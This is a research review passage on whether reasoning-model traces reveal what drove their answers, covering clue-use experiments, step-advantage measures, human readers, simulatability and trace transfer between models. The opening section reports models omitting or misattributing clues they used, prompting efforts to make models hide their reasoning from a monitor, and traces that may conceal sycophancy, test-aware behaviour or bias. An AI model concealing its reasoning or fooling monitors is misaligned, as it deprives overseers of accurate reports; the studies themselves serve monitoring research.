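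METR's researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. To find out whether a clue required a chain of thought, they gave the model variations of the clue and demanded an immediate answer. The clue counted as requiring one if the model was right at most 1% of the time. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

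In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model worked it out. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem itself. The model has to solve a hard clue to use it, and it does that in the text. Anthropic's seemingly opposite finding, that disclosure falls as questions get harder, concerns the difficulty of the question, which makes a ready-made answer more useful.

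However, the figure uses a relaxed standard. A trace passes if it shows the main steps, even if it misstates where they came from. In METR's invented example, the clue reads "7 + 8 * 2". The model could write that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23, and the trace would still pass. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even on complex clues. A reader can therefore expect to find the calculation, but not necessarily the true reason the model made it.

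METR also tested whether this is enough to catch the behaviour. OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the trace, but not the prompt, and judged whether the model had used a clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 3.8% of those without. It did about as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. The runs without clues involved easier problems and different prompts, which METR acknowledges as a weakness. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice. If one run in a thousand used a clue, 100,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones.

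Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a prompt that pressed the models to use them. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. To test the opposite case, expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to get the models to conceal their reasoning. One prompt had the model speak like a caveman who never shows his steps. The model claimed to read numbers from the stars but still wrote out the division that produced them. With the prompters' best efforts, the models rarely disclosed their use of easy clues, but this did not hold for hard ones. METR says this does not show that the models cannot conceal their reasoning, because training might succeed where prompting failed.

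METR found that when a behaviour takes several steps of reasoning, such as planning to deceive a supervisor, the trace almost always contains enough for an automatic monitor to notice. This does not change the earlier findings on simpler influences, and METR agrees that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value. Its researchers say a trace may not reveal, for example, when a model agrees with the user's opinion, behaves slightly differently during a test, or lets an applicant's membership of a protected group affect how it rates a CV.

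## Can readers tell which steps mattered?

METR's monitor only had to detect a suspicious calculation in a trace. A person who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has to work out which sentences influenced that answer, and a reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences about one problem.

### Measuring the effect of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this with a quantity from reinforcement learning called a step's advantage. Let s be the question and all the steps so far, a the next step, and y the answer that the model eventually gave. Then

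$$V(s) = P(y \mid s), \qquad Q(s,a) = P(y \mid s, a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

V is the probability that the model reaches y if it continues from s. Q is the same probability once step a is in the text, and the advantage A is Q minus V. To estimate V, the researchers cut the trace at s, had the model finish it 50 times with random sampling, and counted how many continuations ended in y. They repeated this after every step. The method needs no artificial edits because the model only continues its own text.

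Their leading example is a trace for a competition problem in geometry. At step 220, the model writes that it may have made an error in the setup and will check again. At step 305, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates it gave to point A. Step 220 did not change the probability of the final answer at all. Step 305 led the model to a wrong sign in the position of that point, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. With 50 continuations, that is a rise from 26 to 47, so

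$$A \approx \frac{47}{50} - \frac{26}{50} = 0.42.$$

Du and colleagues consider the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. This is a slight overstatement, because step 305 names a particular point, and a reader might expect a specific suspicion to lead further than a vague one. One pair of sentences is too little evidence to show whether readers can generally tell which steps mattered.

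Fifty continuations also give only a rough estimate. The researchers calculated that, in the worst case, comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more, and that detecting a 10-point change would take almost 400 continuations per point. They therefore assumed that the probability stays level between occasional jumps, which let them pool the continuations on either side of a jump. They called a step consequential if the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points and they could attribute it to that one step. When they split the continuations in half, 97–99% of the steps found in one half held up in the other. But the method handles gradual changes poorly. In simulations where the probability rose evenly over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step in 81% of cases. Between 4% and 13% of the real traces showed signs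 of such a gradual rise.

A model may need a step even if the step's advantage is zero. In the triangle problem, almost any continuation from step 4 will state that c is 13, so writing it down barely changes the probability of answering 30. The model may still read the 13 from the text when it adds up the sides. Advantage identifies the points where a trace could have gone another way, while an intervention test is meant to show which text the model uses.

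### Where the decisive steps occur

Du and colleagues studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which wrote ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems. They tested the models' thinking mode, which produces long traces, only with the smallest model and on three of the six problem sets. Consequential steps made up about 1.8% of the smallest model's steps without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it. Responses to hard competition problems nearly always contained at least one consequential step, while many responses to easier problems contained none. This fits the earlier evidence that models often settle on answers to easy problems before they write.

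Thinking mode also raised the share of responses in which the correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onward, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. Their measure doesn't support so strong a claim, because each continuation includes the rest of the model's reasoning. A high value at the start shows that most of this model's traces would reach the right answer, but the model may still need to write out the reasoning to get there.

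The researchers also applied this measure to a hint test. They took 100 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, choosing ones where readers strongly agreed that they had, and added a remark that an expert thinks the poster is not in the wrong. The share of answers that agreed with the expert rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with a consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. With the hint in the prompt, the model usually reached the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote, so even a sentence that openly mentioned the expert made no measurable difference.

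### Can another model find them?

Du and colleagues first tested whether the text reveals which steps are consequential by prompting four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to act as judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers ranked the steps by these estimates and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 if the consequential steps come first. A random ranking scores about 0.02, because so few steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score about 0.6, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations.

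The best judge scored 0.065 on held-out problems from five of the sets and 0.080 on the sixth. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but all scored far below the ceiling. When the researchers instead asked the judges for the probability of the final answer after each step and calculated the differences themselves, the judges did no better than chance.

They then trained critics on the measured probabilities. Each critic was a version of one of the same four models, with an added component that outputs a number. The critics did much better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges below cover critics of all sizes and both groups of test problems.

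| Final answer | Area under the curve | Estimated ceiling | Correct among the top 0.5% of steps | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–29% | 56–72% |

If a critic ranks 1,000 steps and an inspector looks at the top five, about three of them will be consequential when the steps come from incorrect responses, but at most one will be when they come from correct responses.

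This difference may arise partly because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one that states the final answer. The models tended to produce a wrong answer suddenly at the end instead of building up to it. A critic can learn to pick out such steps without understanding what went wrong. Mistakes may also be easier to recognise than good ideas, especially for readers who were given the correct answer, as these were. In correct responses written without thinking mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks were more likely to be consequential than other steps. But some self-checks lead nowhere, like step 220 in the geometry problem, so recognising a self-check is not enough to tell whether it mattered.

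The difference also depends on the definition of advantage. When Du and colleagues measured progress towards the correct answer instead of towards the answer the model gave, the critics did worse overall, and relative to chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones.

Critics with 1.7 billion parameters performed about as well as those with 27 billion. This suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps matter, since advantage also depends on the model. A remark that helps a weak model find an error may make little difference to a strong one that would have found it anyway. But the evidence comes from small models of a single family, almost entirely on mathematics, and the judges belonged to that family too. A much stronger judge might find more information in the text. Critics trained on thinking-mode traces were even further below their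 ceiling, though the researchers could test this with only one small model.

### Human readers

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave people a similar problem. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 primary-school word problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. They turned off random sampling, so any change had to come from the removal. A language model rated how similar the old and new versions were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

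They then recruited 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 questions, which showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four would change the target if removed. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin. They earned extra pay for high scores and took a median of 44 seconds per question.

On average, participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reached 48%. A technical education, experience with AI and longer thought made no measurable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (42% according to the paper's abstract).

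Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1, clearly above chance, but 20.9% on traces from Qwen3, which is below chance. Levy and colleagues stress that people failed with both models. There were only 50 questions in all, so some of the difference may come from which sentences they happened to include.

What the test counts as an influence also matters. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct option is an earlier sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. Without it, the model starts writing about what to find first instead. Most readers would look for an earlier sentence that contains the 60-metre figure, and one of the four options does, but the model can do without that option because the figure is also in the question.

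This shows that the text steers the model in ways a reader wouldn't expect, but not that the reader has misunderstood why the model answers 540. The test concerns the next sentence, and the models solved all of these problems, so removing an influential sentence may alter only the order or wording of the solution. In another question, for example, the target sentence divides 16 by 4, and the altered version starts to multiply 16 by 0.25. Levy and colleagues treat identifying such links correctly as necessary for understanding the model's process. That is reasonable for readers who want to follow the process sentence by sentence, but many only want to know what decided the result.

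### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test of a rationale is whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, as it should if it describes how the model decides. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said that bacon sandwiches were hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually sound but gave the reader a wrong idea of the model.

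For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, and dropped those to which the explanation implied no answer. Let C be the set of remaining questions, h(x′) the answer a reader infers for question x′, and o(x′) the model's actual answer. The precision of the explanation is then the share of matches,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\,[\,h(x') = o(x')\,].$$

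For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the readers were crowd workers who had passed an entrance test, with three assigned to each question. For a second task, in which a model picks the reply people would prefer, GPT-4 replaced the human readers because it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

| Explanation | StrategyQA, human readers | Preferred replies, GPT-4 as reader |
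|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, written after the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, written after the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to do better, because the model writes them first and can base its answer on them, but they found no clear difference. They also found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between an explanation's precision and how convincing people found it. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of this gap between plausibility and faithfulness on conceptual grounds, and these data support the warning. The gap is also a reason to be cautious about ratings of rationales by users or by experts such as doctors and lawyers.

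The precision figures have no proper baseline, because nobody made predictions without an explanation. A model answers most everyday questions correctly, so a reader who knows the facts will often predict its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that it is difficult to make sure people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. But the explanations made some difference, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues forced the model to justify an answer it had not chosen.

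Later researchers added the missing comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it out in two phases. A predictor P sees the original question x, the model's answer y and the changed question x′, and then makes a second prediction with the explanation e:

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x').$$

Only the improvement from the first phase to the second counts in the explanation's favour.

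Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this comparison with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to altered StrategyQA questions. After they saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the same question a second time.

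The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had altered the question. With 100 questions of each type, these differences amount to a few answers. The abstract's statement that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy is therefore too strong for the human results.

Participants' comments help explain the pattern. Explanations helped when they named a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one participant learned from an explanation that a national programme provides school lunches, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are sure of getting one. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to expect the model to call police work dangerous and to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

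Language models that made the same kind of predictions gained much more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so some of their gain may come from declining less often. The judge matched the human predictions only about 60% of the time on the questions that people also answered. This is weak agreement for yes-or-no questions, so it is doubtful that models can stand in for human readers.

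Two further papers used models as predictors and reached opposite results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations contained useful information about future answers for every model tested, and that a model's explanations of itself carried information that an outside observer lacked. The second finding would be hard to explain if the explanations were only plausible stories. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), none of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8, did better with explanations from two Qwen models than with the transcript alone. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

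Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The positive result includes tasks such as predicting heart disease from patient data, where an explanation can state a rule that applies to the next patient. The negative result concerns unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, which are harder to reduce to a rule and are also what people are most likely to want explained. Readers also can't predict free-form text exactly. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that a reader may be able to infer which event a news summary will mention but not its wording.

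### Scores for legibility and coverage

Developers who want to track whether traces remain readable need a method that takes fewer resources than experiments like these. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text unaided. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to arrive at the same output. The scoring prompt illustrates both with examples about a right triangle whose legs are 3 and 4, and the model's final answer is 5 in each example.

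| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, although the question is in English | 0 | 4 |
| The arithmetic without any mention of the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only a statement that √25 = 5 has to be computed | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, which the trace then rejects for an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the scores to five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer. They included only traces that led to correct answers, so that confused traces from failed attempts would not affect the result. As percentages of the maximum, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. In basic checks of the scorer, legibility scores fell sharply when the researchers encoded the text or rewrote it in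 a fictional language, and coverage scores fell when they deleted steps.

A developer can therefore use these scores to notice when a new model has begun to write gibberish or leave out its working. As Emmons and colleagues say, the scores do not measure faithfulness. The last trace in the table earns full marks even though the model ends up rejecting the derivation that supports its answer. Coverage measures whether the trace contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer, but a model that remembered the answer may not have needed any of that reasoning. A trace in which the model says it guessed on a multiple-choice question also receives full coverage, even if the model did not guess.

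The scores also don't measure whether a reader can find the steps that mattered. The rubric allows any number of wrong turns, as long as the necessary reasoning is somewhere in the text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, yet people who read its solutions to much easier problems identified the influential sentence only 38% of the time. A model does the scoring, with no human reader, and a capable model may fill a gap in the reasoning without noticing it. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer's ability affects which steps a trace can skip without losing marks.

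### When readers see only a summary

Emmons and colleagues scored internal traces rather than the summarised reasoning that some systems show their users. They could therefore include only models whose internal traces they could obtain, which were two of Google's own and three with openly available weights. Levy and colleagues had to leave out Claude and ChatGPT because they lacked similar access. A high legibility score for an internal trace is therefore weak evidence that the text an ordinary user sees is legible.

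A trace may already omit an influence on the answer, and whoever or whatever summarizes it then chooses which parts to keep. A language model doing this has to judge which steps are worth reporting, and the judges in the study by Du and colleagues were poor at that even when they could see the whole response. A summary of the geometry trace might accurately state that the model checked its setup several times and corrected a mistake, but it would read just as well if it didn't mention the correction. Young found signs of a hint in many traces but not in the final answers, and a summary focused on the argument for the answer could easily leave out those signs.

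The user also can't check the selection. To estimate the advantage of step 305, an experimenter has to give the model the exact text of the first 304 steps and let it continue, and a summary doesn't contain that text. Continuing from the summary would measure the model's response to the summary, which may be quite different from its response to its own trace.

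## Can one model's reasoning guide another model?

In experiments on cross-model transfer, researchers take a reasoning trace from one model (the provider) and put it where a second model (the receiver) would normally write its own. The receiver then answers the question.

Suppose a small model that often gets the triangle problem wrong reads the six steps and answers 30. It may have followed the argument or copied the 30 from the last step, or it might have got this one right without the trace. The answer is the same in each case, so a high score after transfer doesn't show whether or how the trace helped.

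### Accuracy and agreement

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) exchanged traces among five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. To prevent models from simply copying the answer, they had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence that stated it and leave the others unchanged. Their main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model calculates a clinical value from a patient note.

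Let R(x, z) be the answer that receiver R gives to question x after reading trace z, let R′ be another model that reads the same trace, and let a be the correct answer. The two measures for a question are

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbf{1}[R(x,z) = a], \qquad \text{consistency} = \mathbf{1}[R(x,z) = R'(x,z)],$$

where **1** stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The researchers averaged accuracy over questions, and consistency over questions and pairs of models. For example, suppose five models read the same trace and answer 27, 27, 27, 31 and 31. Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on 27 and one agrees on 31, so consistency is 40%. It would still be 40% if the correct value were 12.

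Shared traces raised consistency on MedCalc-Bench from a baseline of 25% to 66%. This was a strong effect, since a single model reasoning for itself repeated its own answer across runs only about 20% to 50% of the time. But much of the agreement was on wrong answers. Average accuracy never exceeded about 40%, and two models cannot both be right more often than that on average. At 66% consistency, at least a quarter of all comparisons between two models must have ended in the same wrong answer.

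The table gives the percentage of MedCalc-Bench questions that each receiver answered correctly, with stated answers removed from the traces.

| Author of the trace | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| The receiver itself | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
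| GPT-OSS 20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ 32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO 32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

GPT-OSS-20B answered 45 questions correctly with no trace, 43 with its own traces, and only 24 with traces from the 1.5B model. The format may be partly responsible, because the trace appeared where the receiver's own reasoning would normally go and wasn't labeled as the work of a weaker model. Presenting the same text as another model's attempt might reduce accuracy less.

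Strong providers helped weak receivers in much the same way. With QwQ's traces, the 1.5B model improved from 14 correct answers to 34. Part of such help can come from copying answers. The 1.5B model got 39 questions right with GPT-OSS's unedited traces but 26 when the final answers were removed, which eliminated about half of its improvement. When QwQ received the 1.5B model's traces, removing the stated answers raised its score from 22 to 30.

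A trace can still give the answer away after its answer sentence is deleted. If the trace for the triangle loses its last line but keeps "c = 13 cm" and the rule for the perimeter, the receiver only has to add three numbers, which is a very small part of the reasoning the problem requires.

### What makes models agree

Pal and colleagues also built traces from several models at once. At each step, two generator models propose three continuations each, of at most 15 tokens. A third model, the evaluator, selects the continuation with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one most predictable to the evaluator. This text is added to the trace, and the process repeats until a generator signals that the reasoning is finished. The procedure resembles a tree of thoughts with a breadth of 1, except that the evaluator scores steps by how predictable they are rather than how promising they look.

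The ensemble traces produced the highest consistency. On a second benchmark, where models must infer the rule behind five input-output pairs, they raised consistency from 54% to 62%. On MedCalc-Bench, receivers given these traces reached 38% to 40% accuracy, about the same as the 37% to 39% they reached with traces from the three larger models. Both results would be expected from the selection rule, because text that is unsurprising to one model is probably easy for others to follow, but a common mistake can be just as unsurprising as a correct step.

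In a user study, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare each rated traces from two single models and two ensembles for five MedCalc-Bench problems. Methods with higher consistency tended to get better ratings for clarity, ease of following and the reader's confidence in having understood, while accuracy was less closely related to the ratings. With only four methods, this pattern is weak evidence. Participants also didn't use the traces to solve problems, because many lacked the necessary medical knowledge, so the ratings measure how plausible the traces seemed. On a five-point scale, participants rated GPT-OSS's traces more than a point lower for clarity than DAPO's, although the two sets were about equally useful to other models.

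The researchers then trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek-AI used for R1, and gave their traces to the five original models. When the traces came from a 1.5B model distilled from R1, training raised the receivers' consistency from 11% to 39% but barely changed their accuracy, which went from 30% to 29%. When the traces came from a 3B Llama model, training raised the receivers' consistency from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%. The first result shows that training can make a model's text better at leading other models to the same answer without making that answer correct more often. Two models are too few to show which result is typical.

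### Copying an answer or continuing an argument

To find out when a trace becomes useful, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, divided each trace into ten parts of similar length. They tested the receiver with the first part, then with the first two, and so on. The three providers had 4 to 20 billion parameters, and the four receivers were weaker models with 0.6 to 8 billion.

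At each point they used the partial trace in two ways. In forced answering, as in the early-answering test, the receiver had to answer at once, which measures what it can get directly from the text. In free continuation, it could reason further first, which also measures whether it can build on an unfinished argument.

When given complete traces, the receivers scored almost as well as their providers. The gap averaged 0.17 percentage points on AIME, a mathematics competition; 0.46 on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions with up to ten options; and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what they own. On AIME, the receivers had solved only 16% to 46% of the problems with their own reasoning, while the providers solved 70% to 84%. From these final scores alone, the weaker models seem to have gained the stronger models' ability.

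The partial traces suggest a less impressive explanation for AIME, which is that the receivers were mostly copying the answer from the trace. Cheng and colleagues recorded when the correct answer first appeared in the trace, which they call answer leakage, and when each receiver first answered correctly. Under forced answering, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after leakage. The four receivers also improved almost together, although their own abilities differed considerably.

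Under free continuation, 88.11% of first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared in the trace, so the receivers had to produce the rest of the solution themselves. This figure overstates how much the trace helped, because it includes problems the receivers could have solved alone. However, it is probably a little too low as a measure of successes before leakage, because the researchers detected leakage by searching the trace for the correct number. An answer such as 25 can appear by coincidence as an intermediate value before the provider has solved the problem. The same coincidences would make the 94.5% slightly too high.

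To see what helped, the researchers selected 494 partial traces that came before any leakage and led to a correct answer on a problem the receiver had failed without a trace. A language model sorted them by content. In 47.57% the trace mainly offered an approach, and in 47.37% it already contained a concrete intermediate result. The rest were mixed or unclear. One approach concerned a game in which players remove one or four tokens in turn. The trace defined a losing position as one from which every move leaves the opponent in a winning position, and the receiver worked out the pattern. In a problem about three numbers that add up to 300, the trace had already derived the equation

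$$100(ab + bc + ca) - abc = 2{,}000{,}000,$$

which the receiver still had to solve. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the almost equal split is only approximate.

On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64.4% of first successes under forced answering came before the trace stated the answer, and the receivers' scores already differed before they had seen any of the trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the receivers' prior knowledge. Guessing may also contribute. A receiver that guesses independently among ten options at five different points has a 41% chance of being right at least once, and its first correct guess would count as a success. A correct guess is very unlikely on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

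In ZebraLogic, the answer is a table of assignments, which a trace usually fills in gradually. Under forced answering, 40.1% of first successes came before the complete table appeared. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the text already contained an average of 82.8% of the entries when receivers first succeeded. Under free continuation, the average was 37.7%. The receivers could therefore work out the rest of a table from the clues and little more than a third of the entries, but needed most of the entries when they had to answer immediately.

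The researchers also tested whether the provider could stop once receivers agreed. On AIME with forced answering, stopping as soon as two receivers agreed lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points compared with the provider. When four receivers had to agree at two consecutive points, accuracy did not fall, but the provider had to write 82% of its trace. Of these stable agreements, 91.67% came after the answer had leaked into the trace, so agreement was most reliable when receivers could copy the answer.

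### Model family and size

*CoT-X* (2025) reports a larger comparison. Eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families each served as both provider and receiver of reasoning traces on 7,501 medical exam questions. Transfer worked best within a family. Between families, DeepSeek traces helped Qwen receivers more than Qwen traces helped DeepSeek receivers. Traces were more helpful when either the provider or the receiver was larger.

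The advantage within families may arise because related models write and read reasoning in similar formats. The difference between the two directions may simply reflect how much better the Qwen models were at these questions to begin with. The 8B Qwen model led its 7B DeepSeek counterpart by more than 40 percentage points. A Qwen receiver may therefore score well after reading a DeepSeek trace because it needs the trace less.

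Summaries made the models' traces easier to exchange. When receivers could read only 64 tokens of reasoning, they averaged 52% with a summary and 37% with the first 64 tokens of the original trace. Summaries helped small receivers and pairs from different families most. *CoT-X* attributes the benefit to the evidence that summaries preserve. But the shortest summaries also kept the provider's conclusion, which the first 64 tokens of a long trace will rarely include. Pal and colleagues removed stated answers, but *CoT-X* did not, so some of the 15-point difference may come from copying.

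A strong model's trace can also be hard for a weak one to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models. The receivers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. They read growing portions of a trace and could write up to 1,024 tokens of their own. Let μ(t) be the receivers' average accuracy after reading a share t of the trace. The main score, which the researchers call first-order transfer utility, is the average

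$$U = \frac{1}{50}\left[\mu(2\%) + \mu(4\%) + \dots + \mu(100\%)\right].$$

A trace scores high if it helps from the beginning and low if it is useless until its last line. The researchers used only problems that all 12 providers had solved. This matters for the comparison with *CoT-X*, where a larger provider's advantage may come partly from its traces reaching the right answer more often.

With correct traces only, the more accurate providers were no longer the more helpful ones. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but came eleventh for transfer. OpenReasoning-32B was eighth for accuracy, at 58%, and second for transfer. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer was −0.39, a weak relationship among only 12 models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are clear exceptions, since they tied for the third-highest accuracy and came first and third for transfer.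 The abstract's statement that the highest-performing models rank lowest fits the two GPT-OSS models (eleventh and ninth) but not the next two.

Longer traces generally transferred better, possibly because they leave out fewer steps. Another possible reason is that the answer appears early and many sentences of checking follow, as in some traces on easy questions. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores from portions that did not yet contain the correct answer. The new ranking agreed fairly well with the old one (average correlation 0.84). The ranking also changed little with the choice of receiver.

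Emmons and colleagues collected their legibility ratings from a strong language model, which may overlook a missing step. A 1B model will probably fail where the step is missing. GPT-OSS-120B's concise traces may omit the steps that it can do without writing out.

To supervise strong models, weak models also have to recognise bad reasoning. The researchers asked Phi-3-Mini to judge whether complete traces were correct. On mathematics problems, it raised fewer false alarms about providers whose traces transferred well. Transfer scores had a rank correlation with precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) of 0.90 when another model had inserted the errors and 0.87 when the errors were the providers' own. On graduate-level science questions, no relationship remained once the researchers controlled for trace length. Phi-3-Mini was only slightly better than chance at judging those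 traces, probably because it didn't know the facts it needed to check. A clear trace can supply the missing steps of a calculation, but a reader who doesn't know the value of a constant can't tell that the trace has it wrong.

### Training a smaller model on traces

In all these experiments, the receiver loses the benefit as soon as the trace is gone. Distillation can make the benefit last, because a student model learns from a teacher's traces during training.

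A model can learn to reason from another model's traces with little training. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters gave similar results.

Training on the traces probably taught the students little new mathematics and seems mainly to have made them more reliable at things they could already do sometimes. Li and colleagues compared the trained students with the original models, giving the original models several attempts at each problem and having a perfect judge pick the best one. On a set of olympiad problems, training helped about as much as allowing 2 to 16 attempts. Students that rarely succeeded even with several attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, gained little.

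The researchers then damaged the traces in different ways to find out which features the student needs. They started with 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and trained a new copy of the student on each damaged version. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
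| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| 33% of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

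The table supports a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Correct traces raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Wrong answers removed a third of that gain (3.2 points), and random digits removed almost half (4.3 points). Shuffling or replacing a third of the steps lowered accuracy by about as much as these changes to content. When every digit was random, the student could no longer do mathematics.

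Structure and content are also hard to separate in this experiment. A step about combinatorics in the middle of a geometry solution both breaks the order of the argument and adds irrelevant content. A trace with a wrong final answer may consist mostly of correct steps. The data show that a student can learn from traces with many local errors, as long as most steps build on what came before. In the earlier experiment with swapped traces, by contrast, small models gained nothing from text unrelated to the problem.

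Some student models learned the wording of reasoning without its function. After training on shuffled traces, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on mixed steps wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1. Boppana and colleagues interpreted changes of direction in DeepSeek-R1's traces as mostly genuine signs of uncertainty. The same words in a student's trace may only imitate the teacher, so this interpretation needs to be tested separately for each distilled model.

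Whether a trace avoids unnecessary steps can also depend on the training data. Puduppully and colleagues trained their small models on solutions that contained unnecessary calculations. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of the resulting traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after training on the shortest solutions. This is another reason not to treat a neat derivation as a sign of planning.

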